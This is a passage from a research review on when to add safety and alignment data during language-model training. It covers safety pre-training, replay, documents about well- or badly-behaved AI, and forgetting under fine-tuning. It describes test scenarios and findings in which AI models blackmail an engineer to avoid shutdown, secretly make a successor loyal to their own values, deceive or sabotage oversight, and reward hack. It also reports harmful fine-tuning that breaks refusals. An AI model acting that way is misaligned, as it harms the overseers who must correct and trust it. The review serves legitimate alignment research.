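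Sam and colleagues also trained linear probes to separate safe from harmful web pages. The probes worked better the earlier the safety data began, and the advantage was larger with markers. This fits the SafeBeam results, because SafeBeam depends on the model distinguishing harmful text from safe text. The probe results explain little about refusals under ordinary sampling, where the model with the clearest separation was not the safest. Cao and colleagues' findings suggest a reason, because benign fine-tuning left the model able to recognize harmful requests but made it less likely to refuse the requests it recognized as harmful.

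### Timing or amount?

Models that start safety training earlier can also receive more safety data, which makes it hard to separate the effect of timing from that of quantity. A model that starts at 0% can receive safety data throughout all 600 billion tokens, while one that starts at 20% has 480 billion left and one that starts at 60% has 240 billion. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but argue that timing must matter beyond quantity, because more safety data did not consistently produce a safer model.

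That reply works only if more safety data is always better, but too much could be as unhelpful as too little. In the 4chan experiment, steered models improved until toxic text made up 10% of the corpus and then got worse. If safety data behaves similarly, the models that started at 20% or 60% may have done well because they received a moderate amount, and spreading the same amount over the whole of pre-training might have worked equally well. The SafeBeam results are even harder to attribute to timing, since the earliest start also gave the model the most practice with the marker.

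Chance may also explain some of the differences. The published error ranges for attack success come from sampling replies five times, not from repeating the pre-training. Each run took 32 H100 chips six or seven days, which costs roughly $10,000 at two dollars per chip-hour, so a well-funded laboratory could afford to repeat two of the settings a few times.

Sam and colleagues offer two hypotheses about the cause. The first is that safety data at the very start interferes with learning the basics of language and leaves the model with shallow rules, while later safety data can build on concepts the model has already formed. The second is that an early start helps SafeBeam because the link between the marker and harmful text is reinforced throughout training. The probe results support the second hypothesis. The ability scores don't support the first. If early safety data had interfered with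 learning the basics, the model that started at 0% should have scored lower, but it had the highest average.

A fair test of timing would hold the amount constant, as Glarou and Jaggi did when they varied the start of knowledge suppression.

### The same data, early or late

Minder and colleagues ran a similar test with a different kind of safety data. A language model wrote short first-person comments on about 10% of the documents in the corpus, judging what the documents described against a written set of principles. The researchers then pre-trained five models with 3 billion weights each on 500 billion tokens. One model trained on the comments throughout pre-training. Another trained on the same comments only in mid-training, with the original documents repeated as context but not trained on again. These two models learned from exactly the same tokens. A third trained on the comments at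 both stages, and the other two trained without them, one on a corpus with the harmful documents filtered out. All five had the same post-training.

All three models trained on comments resisted hostile prompts better than the two trained without them. Adding the comments in mid-training worked at least as well as including them from the start.

The results for values were different. On moral dilemmas unlike anything in the training data, the model with early comments chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the mid-training model. The gap was only about 4 points in a smaller pair of models, which had 1.7 billion weights and were trained on 100 billion tokens. Minder and colleagues conclude that small experiments may underestimate the benefit of starting early. Sam and colleagues trained their 1.7-billion-weight models on more than 100 billion tokens, but they tested compliance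 with harmful requests, not choices in dilemmas.

Adding the comments early also failed to protect refusals from later training. When Minder and colleagues trained the finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples, compliance with plain harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, with no clear advantage for the models trained on the comments early. Those models did keep their lead on values. The refusal result is much less encouraging than the one Maini and colleagues reported after training on GSM8K. The comments may protect refusals less than the rewritten pages and refusal dialogues do, or the chemistry data may be a harsher test than school mathematics.

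Replay solved the problem with fewer resources than any change to pre-training. When the researchers mixed 3,000 of the original safety examples into the chemistry data, compliance stayed at about 2% in every model. Replay worked better here than it had for Qi, Zeng and colleagues, perhaps because these examples came from the models' own post-training rather than another source.

Replay depends on the cooperation of whoever does the fine-tuning. Li, Tang and colleagues fine-tuned SafeLM on harmful examples, with a few safety examples mixed in, and its attack success rate rose above 75%, or above 60% with SafeBeam. Their own method inserts a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" after every passage of up to about 100 words, in both pre-training and post-training. It kept the rate to 7% under the same attack, and models trained on the verdicts only in post-training stopped giving them much sooner.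 But to get this protection, the developer had to mix in safety examples and prompt the model to give a verdict before it replied. Without those two steps, the rate was 20.75% after benign fine-tuning and 79.5% after adversarial fine-tuning. The method therefore suits a company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers, but gives little protection once the weights are public.

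## Training on documents about how AI systems behave

Teaching a model to refuse harmful requests guards against misuse by its users but does little to stop the model from misbehaving on its own, for instance by deceiving its developers or resisting a shutdown. Web text, including novels, film plots and research papers, describes many AI systems that do this, and a model trained on such text may learn to predict the same behavior from any AI, including itself. If so, training on text about well-behaved AI systems should reduce misbehavior. It greatly improves results on multiple-choice tests, and adding the text at the very end of pre-training works nearly as well as including it throughout. Results on more realistic tests are mixed, and a small amount of conflicting fine-tuning data can reverse the effect.

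### Four models with different reading about AI

*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, an Anthropic study by Hu, Wright and colleagues, gave an early sign that training a model on descriptions of a behaviour can change how it behaves. The documents discussed reward hacking (earning a good score without doing the task properly) but never demonstrated it. Training on them could make reward hacking either more or less common.

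Tice, Radmard and colleagues, in *Alignment Pretraining*, took the idea to pre-training. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of mid-training data. A billion of the mid-training tokens were multiple-choice questions, so that the models would know the format of the test. Only the text about AI differed between the four main models:

- The baseline had whatever the web contains about AI.
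- The filtered model had almost none. A program removed documents with terms such as "OpenAI" or "HAL 9000", and documents that mention an intelligent machine along with a word such as "kills". This took out about 9% of the pre-training data, which the researchers replaced by repeating other documents.
- A third model had the ordinary text plus 5.5 billion tokens, about 1% of the total, of synthetic documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts well.
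- A fourth had the same amount of text in which the AI acts badly.

The test has 4,174 scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned action. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. The misaligned action always brings some advantage, such as survival or more power. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the scenarios from essays, interviews and a textbook on AI safety. Language models then generated the synthetic documents from 2,671 of these scenarios, with about 2,800 good examples for each, in formats such as news articles, research papers and stories. The other 1,503 scenarios, which came from the textbook, had no matching documents and served as a held-out set.

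The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. Random guessing would give 50%. After post-training, the models had a prompt describing them as helpful, honest and harmless.

| Text about AI | Base model | Base model, held-out | After post-training | After post-training, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
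| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

Training on examples of good AI behavior worked far better than filtering out text about AI. In many of the examples, the AI considers the misaligned action and explains why it rejects it. Training data with no text about AI lacks these explanations.

All four models went through the same post-training, with supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations followed by DPO. It helped three of them but not the one with good examples, whose rate without a system prompt rose from 9% to 13%. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch in the data, because the safety examples in post-training dealt with misuse, such as requests for toxic text or dangerous information, while the synthetic documents dealt with deception and power-seeking. Forgetting could also explain a rise this small, since post-training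 added about 4 billion tokens on other subjects.

Oddly, the model with bad examples was the worst before post-training and clearly better than the baseline afterwards. The researchers compare this to the 4chan experiment, in which exposure to toxic text made toxicity easier to correct. But when they added bad examples only near the end of pre-training, the models chose the misaligned action 42% to 43% of the time after post-training, compared with 34% for the baseline. Perhaps a model needs time to turn bad examples into something that post-training can use. Nobody has tested that, and the researchers say they lack a clear explanation.

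### Throughout pre-training or only at the end

For the comparison of stages, the researchers made two more models with good examples, both from the baseline's pre-training run. One had 500 million tokens of them spread over mid-training. The other finished mid-training normally and then trained on the same 500 million tokens, mixed half and half with text from mid-training. These are the rates of misaligned choices on the main questions:

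| Good examples | Tokens of examples | Base model | After post-training, no system prompt | After post-training, helpful-and-harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Mid-training only | 0.5 billion | 6% | 24% | 14% |
| Final billion tokens | 0.5 billion | 1% | 15% | 9% |

Adding the documents during mid-training gave about 80% of the improvement with the prompt but only half without one, so the paper's conclusion that mid-training captures most of the benefit holds only with the prompt. Adding them in the final billion tokens gave over 90% in both cases. The two late models saw the same documents, so concentrating them just before post-training evidently worked better than mixing them into a hundred times as much other text.

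This is good evidence that late training is efficient, but poor evidence about whether early training adds anything, because the model with examples throughout had eleven times as many of them, including the mid-training ones. None of the models had good examples only early in training. Minder and colleagues, who matched the data, found that an early start helped with moral dilemmas and made no difference to refusals, so the benefit of starting early may depend on the behaviour.

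Adding the documents late in training is still attractive to developers because it is cheap and lets them revise the documents and try again without repeating pre-training. A full run cost about $35,000, so training on an extra billion tokens would cost roughly $60. Generating the documents costs more, about $500 per billion tokens.

Ability fell only slightly. The baseline averaged 49% on seven standard tests, the model with good examples throughout 45%, and the two late models 47%. Most of the 4-point loss came from two tests, one of science and one of everyday physical reasoning, where scores fell by 11 points each. A model that combined filtering with good examples throughout lost nothing on the physical reasoning test and only a point on the science test, but lost 11 points on school mathematics. Because the losses fell on different tests in different models, they look more like variation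 between training runs than an effect of the documents, and each model was trained only once.

### How much the test can show

One concern is that the researchers made the documents from the test questions. Results on held-out questions rule out simple memorisation, but the same model wrote both sets of questions, in the same format and about similar risks. Text less closely related to the test had much less effect. In one variant, the researchers used 881 million tokens of classic fiction rewritten to include a kind AI character, such as a companion for Huckleberry Finn. This text helped far less than the targeted documents, even though it contained more tokens.

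A reader of an early draft of *Alignment Pretraining* guessed that much of the effect came from the similarity between the documents and the questions. The researchers replied that the stories had perhaps a twentieth as many direct descriptions of how an AI should behave. Both could be right, but personality tests point towards a narrow effect. The good examples hardly changed broad traits such as agreeableness, and post-training removed most of the differences in darker traits such as psychopathy.

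The multiple-choice format is a second problem. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when prompted to be helpful and harmless, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. So the questions have obvious right answers, and a model's score mainly reflects which character it takes on. That is useful to know, but choosing a letter is very different from behaving well over hours of work with real tools.

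An ordinary assistant can do well on this test without special documents. OLMo-2 7B, an open model of about the same size, chose the misaligned action 7.7% of the time with the helpful-and-harmless prompt, compared with 9.3% for the best model in the first table. Without a prompt, it did slightly worse than that model, at 17% against 13%. OLMo-2 7B is more capable, averaging 64% on the seven ability tests. The 25-point gap between good examples and the baseline may therefore reflect the weakness of the baseline as much as the effect of the documents.

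Finally, the experiment doesn't compare pre-training with fine-tuning. No model was taught the same lessons through chat examples in post-training, and the safety data used at that stage covered something else. The results show that the documents add to the effect of one particular kind of post-training. Post-training on the same lessons might have worked as well without the documents.

### Do models drift back towards pre-training?

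One argument for acting early is that later training wears off and the model returns to its old habits. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this elasticity. They treat a language model as a program that compresses text, since predicting a text well and compressing it well amount to the same thing. They then ask what happens to the compression of a large dataset (pre-training) and a small one (alignment training) when a little new data arrives. Under their assumptions, the product

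|Dᵢ| · Δᵢ

is about the same for both datasets, where |Dᵢ| is the size of dataset i and Δᵢ is the change in how well the model fits it. If the pre-training corpus is a thousand times larger, the fit to the alignment data changes a thousand times as much. The researchers compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

They report two kinds of evidence. For the first, which they call resistance, they saved three checkpoints during fine-tuning and trained each on text from the others. Moving a model back to an earlier checkpoint gave a lower training loss than moving it forward in all 27 comparisons, though some gaps were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the loss also depends on how predictable the text is, and earlier checkpoints may simply write more predictable text.

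The second effect, rebound, is more striking. The researchers trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe conversation or favourable film reviews, then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models with more of the good training scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. The initial fall was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pre-training. But the second round of training taught the opposite behaviour directly, so the fall could equally come from learning the new examples or from returning towards pre-trained behaviour.

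The theorem also ignores the order of training. Training a model on 500 million tokens of good examples after 550 billion others reduced misaligned choices from 45% to 1%. If only the amounts mattered, the good examples would have had little effect. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the elasticity theory to individual training examples, but it doesn't address the order of training either.

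Harmless fine-tuning is a better test, because it pushes the model toward neither good nor bad behavior. The December 2025 draft of *Alignment Pretraining* reported clear elasticity. After 120 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python exercises, the baseline and the model with bad examples returned to the rates they had before post-training. The 2026 version repeated the test on new models with 728 million tokens, and every model kept roughly the rate it had at the end of post-training. The benefit of the good examples therefore lasted, but the effects of post-training lasted just as well, which removes one reason for preferring pre-training.

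Good examples in pre-training, however, did not consistently protect models against harmful fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned all four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless tips about extreme sports, and in every case the model started giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the model whose pre-training included good examples recommended absolute censorship.

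*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tries to contain this kind of damage by tying the bad behaviour to a special token. The model behaves better when the token is absent from the system prompt, but misalignment rises sharply when it is present. The method therefore confines the behaviour without removing it, much like the "bad" marker in the toxicity experiments.

### What the laboratories found

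OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested the same documents on a model about the size of the company's reasoning model o4-mini. The team trained one copy on 340 million tokens of good examples, another on the same amount of bad examples, and a third on neither. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning, with no safety training.

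On the multiple-choice scenarios, the models ranked in the expected order, with smaller gaps than before. On seven chat tests, which covered behaviors such as deception, blackmail and sabotage of oversight, the models trained on good and bad examples mostly scored similarly, and both did at least as well as the untreated copy. On tests where the model worked as an agent, the three averages did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make questions of alignment more salient to the model, in which case the documents' subject would matter more than whether they show good or bad behavior.

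Anthropic had more success with different documents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained base models on text about Claude's constitution, which sets out the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have, and on stories about AI systems that act admirably. The main test puts the model in a fictional company, where it can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The documents reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though none of them was about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the gains lasted through reinforcement learning. Anthropic has used these techniques in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

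There are at least two possible reasons for the difference. Anthropic's documents explain principles and describe a whole character, while OpenAI's were scenarios written to match a test. Anthropic's reinforcement learning also used tasks about harmlessness, which would reinforce the documents, and OpenAI's did not. (Anthropic's document training sits right on the border between stages. *Claude is now alignment pretrained* (2026) points out that it could count as late mid-training or as the first step of post-training, depending on the amount of text and the learning rate.)

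Kutasov and colleagues also make the comparison with fine-tuning that the pre-training experiment lacks. They turned each document about the constitution into a question and answer and trained separate models on the two formats. The models trained on documents learned facts about the constitution better, but did only slightly better on open-ended questions about values.

Chat data could be very effective when it was good enough. One dataset of just 3 million tokens consists of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. Fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on it cut misbehaviour from 22% to about 1%, averaged over three blackmail-type scenarios. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrites each answer to fit the constitution, the rate was 19%. In this case the quality of the answers mattered more than the timing of the training.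 *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) also reports broad gains from post-training alone.

Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, from June 2026, describes similar work on Gemini 3 Flash. Chat fine-tuning improved all four safety tests, which included long conversations with a hostile partner. Mid-training on documents improved most of them and often added to the effect of the chat data, but mid-training was much harder to get right. The team spent weeks without a positive result and often damaged the model's abilities. Early versions could list the desired traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation.

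### When fine-tuning disagrees with the documents

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, looked for the point at which the effect fails. They invented a world in which an AI assigns trading runs to ships' crews. One set of documents describes AI dispatchers who follow a charter that shares out work fairly and never mentions price. Another describes dispatchers who choose whatever is cheapest. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens of one kind or the other, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both motives lead to the same choice. Finally, they tested it on cases where the motives conflict.

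At first, the model trained on charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the model trained on profit documents chose the profitable crew 92% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples (2%) with ones that favoured the other motive, the rates fell to 13% and 46%.

With those 164 examples included, "choose the cheapest crew" fits every fine-tuning example, while the charter fits only 98%. The HANS experiments showed that pre-trained models are good at learning from a few counterexamples, and here that ability worked against the earlier training. The result matters in practice because real post-training data is bound to contain some examples that conflict with a developer's principles.

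Documents did help with rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated, but not reliably. In one experiment, the fine-tuning examples covered five of the charter's seven clauses. On the other two, GLM-4.5-Air complied 19% of the time without the charter documents and 53% of the time with them. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma model improved less, from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank when the researchers removed documents that showed those two clauses in action and kept only descriptions of them. The gains also depended on the post-training method. In another Gemma model, the charter documents added 34 points after supervised fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, but only 8 after reinforcement learning on the same task without written reasoning.

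Baines and colleagues ran most of these experiments only once, in a simple invented setting, and laboratories may have better training methods. But after the 2% change, the model trained on charter documents no longer chose the crews that the charter required, even though it still recited the charter and said it preferred rules to profit about as often as before. This should worry anyone who relies on interviews to check a model's values.

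## Mixing fine-tuning data into pre-training

In the experiments with documents about AI, models that saw the documents earlier often saw more of them too, so it is unclear whether starting earlier makes the effects last longer. Feng and colleagues studied the same question with music, chemistry and general instructions, and in one experiment they held the amount of data fixed. Their models usually kept a skill better through later fine-tuning if they had seen some of its training data during pre-training, even when this made no visible difference at first. But only someone who controls pre-training can do this, and changes to fine-tuning work well enough for several of the problems it addresses.

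### Three stages and four chains

Feng and colleagues trained each model as follows:

1. They pre-trained it on C4, the cleaned collection of web pages. In the runs with early exposure, they mixed in some or all of the data for the second stage.
2. They post-trained it on a smaller dataset to teach it a particular skill.
3. They fine-tuned it on 200 million tokens of something else, as a customer might, and did nothing to protect the earlier skill.

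The last two stages used MusicPile (text about music), ChemPile (chemistry) and FLAN (instructions with answers) in four chains: music then chemistry, music then instructions, instructions then chemistry, and instructions then music. Most of the models had 135 million weights and were pre-trained on about 10 billion tokens. The larger ones had 1.03 billion weights and were pre-trained on 20 billion tokens. The post-training dataset had at most 300 million tokens, and no model trained on it more than once during pre-training, so it made up at most about 3% of the pre-training text.

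Models this small score close to chance on most ability tests, so the researchers measured loss on held-out text. They measured loss on the skill right after post-training (the immediate loss) and again after the customer's fine-tuning (the retained loss).

Retained loss alone can mislead, because a model that the customer fine-tunes very gently forgets little music but also learns little chemistry. Feng and colleagues therefore fine-tuned every model at several learning rates and plotted music loss against chemistry loss. For each kind of pre-training, they drew a trade-off curve through the runs that no other run beat on both losses. A lower curve means that the customer's model retains more music at the same chemistry loss.

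### Equal after post-training, unequal later

In the first controlled experiment, the researchers varied how much of the music data the model saw in pre-training, from none to all of it, and then post-trained the model on music until the loss on held-out music stopped falling. Music loss immediately after post-training hardly changed. But after further fine-tuning on chemistry, music loss was lower the more music the model had seen in pre-training. This held for music datasets of 30, 150 and 300 million tokens, the smallest of which is 0.3% of the pre-training text.

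The models with early exposure had also made up to one extra pass through the music data, which might explain their advantage. The second experiment therefore used each music example exactly once, in either pre-training or post-training. Music loss right after post-training was lowest when all the music data was in post-training, but after the chemistry stage the models with early exposure had lower music loss.

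The paper concludes that the best split lies between the two extremes, which makes sense for a developer who cares about both losses. But it also reports that the retention loss kept falling as the early share rose, which would favour putting all the fine-tuning data in pre-training if only retention mattered. The experiment shows that some early exposure is better than none, but it doesn't establish how much is best.

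How much mixing worsens the immediate loss may also depend on the set-up. Feng's early progress report on the project, *Resistance to Forgetting*, used general web text as the third stage, and splitting the fine-tuning data evenly between pre-training and post-training usually gave the best immediate loss too.

Both experiments used one fixed recipe for post-training, and a different recipe might have removed the difference. Feng and colleagues tested this by varying the learning rate, batch size and other settings. With 135 million weights, early exposure improved the trade-off curve in all four chains, and the models also kept more of their ability to predict general web text. With a billion weights, it improved both chains that started with music. In the FLAN chain at that size, early exposure made no noticeable difference to how well the instructions survived fine-tuning, although the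 models still kept more general ability. The benefit returned when FLAN was replaced with Tulu 3, a newer mixture of chat, mathematics, code and safety data.

Repeating the experiment on a much larger model would mean pre-training it again, so they looked for signs of the effect in OLMo-2-7B, an open model that was already trained. They fine-tuned its instruction-tuned version on 52 million tokens of chemistry and measured the loss on 50,000 of its old post-training examples before and after. The model forgot least about the examples that were familiar, meaning that its base model had already predicted them well. Among examples that the instruction-tuned model predicted equally well, it forgot the familiar ones about a quarter as much as the unfamiliar ones. This fits the theory, but familiar examples may also resemble ordinary text, which chemistry fine-tuning might disturb less anyway.

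### Replay and dropout in post-training

A developer can also try to make a skill durable by changing the post-training that teaches it. Feng and colleagues tested replay, which made general web text 1% of the post-training data, and dropout, which randomly switched off 2% or 5% of the network's units. In the small models, both methods improved retention after the later fine-tuning, whether used alone or combined with early exposure.

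At a billion weights the two measures had different effects. The table compares models that all had early exposure:

| Added in post-training | Skill kept after fine-tuning | General web text |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | About the same | Same or slightly better |
| Dropout | Better | Worse in many runs |
| Both | Best | Worse in many runs |

Raising replay to 10% did not change this. The researchers suspect they hadn't tuned the dropout rate well enough, which could explain the damage to general ability. Without early exposure, dropout still greatly improved retention in the larger models, and replay did little.

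Feng originally hoped to find a fine-tuning method that would give people who can't change pre-training the benefits of early exposure. One candidate was LoRA, which trains only a small addition to the weights, but it didn't work as a substitute. Post-training all the weights generally gave a better trade-off than LoRA, and early exposure improved the results of both.

### Features that later training cannot reach

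To explain why a little early data has such a lasting effect, Feng and colleagues analysed a two-layer linear network, which multiplies its input by one matrix of weights and then by another. They assumed that all three training stages use the same set of directions, so that the network splits into separate features. Each feature has one weight in each layer, a and b, and its strength in the network is their product. Its contribution to the loss is

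v · (s − a·b)²

where s is the right strength for the current task and v is how much the inputs vary along that feature. If a task never activates the feature, v is 0.

Shared features need the same strength at every stage. Conflicting features are active at every stage, but the post-training data need a different strength from the other two. Specialised features are active only in the post-training data. The argument then has four steps:

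1. A network that starts with tiny weights learns its features one after another, strongest first. The weakest are still near zero when pre-training stops.
2. Ordinary pre-training never activates the specialised features, so it doesn't learn them. Mixing in post-training data gives each one an effective strength, equal to its full strength times the share of that data in the mixture.
3. A feature at exactly zero stays there during post-training. The update to a is proportional to b and the update to b is proportional to a, so if both are zero, neither moves. A model without early exposure can therefore learn the skill only by changing its conflicting features.
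4. The customer's fine-tuning moves the conflicting features again, which damages the skill. It can't move the specialised features, because v is 0 and every update is multiplied by v.

Suppose a specialised feature has strength 10 in the music data, and pre-training lasts long enough to learn any feature with an effective strength above 0.4. If music makes up 5% of the pre-training text, the effective strength is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, and the network learns the feature. At 1% it would be 0.1, and the feature would stay at zero. Suppose there is also a conflicting feature whose right strength is 1 for web text and chemistry but 3 for music. The two features then develop like this:

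| After | No early music: conflicting | No early music: specialised | 5% early music: conflicting | 5% early music: specialised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 1 | 0 | 1.1 | Above 0 |
| Music post-training | 3 | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| Chemistry fine-tuning | 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 |

At the end, the squared error on music is 4 with early exposure and 104 without it. Early exposure gave the network a feature that training on chemistry could not erase. But both networks forgot the same amount, because the error rose by 4 in each during the chemistry stage. The network without early exposure already had an error of 100 before that stage.

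According to the paper's theorem, the network without early exposure forgets more. The proof assumes that pre-training learns the specialised features in place of the conflicting ones. In the example, the network with early exposure would then keep the conflicting feature at 0. Its error on music would be 9 both before and after chemistry, so it would forget nothing. The theorem doesn't prove that early exposure gives a better final score.

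The linear network also doesn't reproduce the finding that real models with and without early exposure were equally good at music right after post-training. In the linear example, the error at that point is 0 with early exposure and 100 without it. Real networks evidently have other ways to learn music late, perhaps because their features overlap and their layers aren't linear.

The third step is the weakest because it requires the weights to be exactly zero. If they are only tiny, the network can still learn the feature, and it learns stronger features faster. In post-training on music alone, the feature has its full strength of 10, twenty times its effective strength in the 5% mixture. A network that could learn the feature from the mixture should therefore be able to learn it in post-training in about a twentieth as many steps.

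The formal conditions in the paper's appendix also contradict each other. One requires the conflicting features to be more than twice as strong as the specialised ones in the post-training data, and another requires the specialised features to be the stronger ones in the mixture. Both conditions cannot hold, because mixing dilutes the two kinds of feature by the same factor. The first condition seems unnecessary, since the example above works without it.

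In *Learning to Remember*, his thesis on the same experiments, Feng (2026) calls the theory a "mechanistic illustration" rather than a proof about modern language models, which seems fair. He also notes that the experiments used distinct subjects, so they don't show what happens when the later data are closely related to the skill or conflict with it. If the theory is right, protection should fail in those cases, because the later data would activate the specialised features. Fine-tuning a model on harmful requests, for example, activates whatever features it uses to refuse them. The linear network also leaves out curvature, meaning how steeply the loss rises as the weights move, which the next section covers.

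### Repeating scarce data in pre-training

Feng and colleagues used each example at most once in pre-training. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, Baek, Monti and colleagues (2026) repeated theirs and tested whether early exposure improves the skill itself. They pre-trained models with a billion weights on 200 billion tokens and mixed in music, chemistry or mathematical proofs. Each dataset had about 300 million tokens, so making it 2% of the pre-training data took about 13 passes through it, and 5% took about 33. They then fine-tuned every model on the same dataset until the loss on held-out text stopped falling.

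| Dataset | Reduction in loss after fine-tuning | Saving in pre-training tokens | Share of the gap to a 3-billion-weight model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 2.0% | 1.75 times fewer | 81% |
| Proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times fewer | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times fewer | 23% |

The saving is how much less pre-training a model with early exposure needed to match an ordinary one. The 133% means that the smaller model beat the larger one on proofs by a third of the original gap. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests rose by up to 6 percentage points in mathematics and 4 in music theory. The models also forgot less general text, because they started fine-tuning closer to the target and needed smaller changes.

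These immediate gains are compatible with the flat immediate loss that Feng and colleagues found. A 2% reduction in a loss of 1.5 is 0.03, which would be hard to see on a chart where the losses range from about 1.4 to 2.2. More repetition may also have produced a larger gain.

Baek and colleagues attribute the result to overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and gets worse on new ones. In fine-tuning, the loss on held-out text began to rise after about five passes through the examples. In pre-training, the surrounding web text kept the model from memorising them, so it could go through them dozens of times and still learn something useful.

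Even diluted data eventually causes overfitting, so the best share depends on the length of pre-training. For music, a 10% share was best for runs under 30 billion tokens but was getting worse by about 50 billion, and beyond 240 billion the best share was 2%. The researchers modelled the held-out loss as a sum of two parts,

L(T) = (A·Tᵇ + C) + G·Tᵍ

where T is the number of pre-training tokens and the other letters are constants that depend on the share, except for A. The part in brackets is the loss on the training examples, which falls because b is negative. The last part is the gap between training and held-out examples, which grows because g is positive. From runs with shares up to 5%, they correctly predicted that a 10% share would start to overfit at around 70 billion tokens.

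Mixing in fine-tuning data early can do harm when there is less of it. When Baek and colleagues cut the music data to 30 million tokens and pre-trained for 120 billion tokens or more, the advantage of early mixing shrank and sometimes became a disadvantage. In a run of 200 billion tokens, adding the music only in the last 20 billion, as 1% of the text, worked better than mixing it in throughout. It even beat a 0.1% mixture used throughout, which also comes to 200 million music tokens over the whole run. With 3 million tokens of music data, the late mixture overfitted too.

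The "fallacy" of the title is the belief that fine-tuning a ready-made model is the cheapest way to specialise. Baek and colleagues estimate that a billion-weight model with early exposure becomes cheaper than a fine-tuned model three times its size after about a trillion tokens of use, because it costs less to run. But both models had trained on only 200 billion tokens. Companies can download small models trained on about 22 trillion tokens, such as K2-Horizon's, which would be much harder to beat. The research comes from DatologyAI, which sells services for improving training data and so has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

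### Replaying general text during fine-tuning

A customer who downloads a finished model can't change its pre-training, but can mix general text into the fine-tuning data. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, measured how much this helps in 1,500 fine-tuning runs. They used models with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights and twelve kinds of text, from emails to legal documents. They found that the loss on general text after fine-tuning follows

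L_after = L_before + A·Dᵝ / ((1 + B·p)·N)ᵅ + E

Here D is the number of different tokens in the fine-tuning data, N is the number of weights, and p is the share of general text mixed in. The other letters are constants for each kind of text. Forgetting grows with the amount of fine-tuning data and shrinks with model size. Mixing in general text has the same effect in the formula as making the model bigger.

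For a dataset of mathematics problems, B is 9,135, so 1% replay is equivalent to making the model 92 times larger and cuts the middle term by a factor of about 28. It cuts the term by a factor of 4 for scientific papers and 2 for Wikipedia, which resembles the pre-training text. The constant E stays at about 0.05 whatever the customer does. Replay gave this protection while hardly changing the loss on the new subject, and in one run of the smallest model it required only 600,000 tokens of general text.

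These figures measure general ability, which is easier to protect than a skill learned in post-training. General web text contains few refusals and little music notation, so replaying it wouldn't help a model retain either skill. In Feng and colleagues' billion-parameter models, replaying web text during post-training helped with web text but did almost nothing for the skill.

More surprisingly, replay can also improve the new skill. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, trained models with 150 million weights on 4 billion tokens in total, with only 4 million unique tokens on the target subject. They measured data efficiency, which is how many times as much target data the baseline would need to reach the same loss. The baseline trained on all the target data at the end, with no general text mixed in.

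| Target data | Replay only | Best mix of replay and early exposure | Share of the gain from replay alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 2.06 times | 4.80 times | 46% |
| Mathematics | 1.85 times | 2.49 times | 67% |
| Code | 1.53 times | 1.53 times | 100% |

The last column uses a logarithmic scale, so each doubling of efficiency is an equal step. Kotha and Liang suggest that replay reduces overfitting and the sudden rise in loss at the start of fine-tuning. Replay no longer helped when three quarters of the target data had already appeared in pre-training.

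Changing the learning-rate schedule helped mathematics and code even more. In ordinary fine-tuning, the learning rate has fallen almost to zero by the end of pre-training, and the customer raises it again. Training on a single continuous schedule, with the target data placed in its final decline, was 6.4 times as data-efficient for mathematics and 9.9 times for code, without any replay. Kotha and Liang therefore ask developers to release the weights from just before that decline, which would give customers some of this benefit without new pre-training.

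The two sets of experiments disagree about which subjects need early exposure. Baek and colleagues found the largest gains for text unlike the web, and in a separate translation experiment the gain grew from about 2% to 5% as they removed Japanese from the pre-training text. In Kotha and Liang's experiments, code was the subject least like the pre-training text, yet adding early exposure to replay didn't improve results on it. Baek and colleagues also report that music models with 10% replay did much worse than models with early exposure and no replay. They used 75 times as much target data and 50 times as much pre-training as Kotha and Liang, and either difference could explain the disagreement. Nobody has run the two designs at the same scale.

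### When changing fine-tuning is enough

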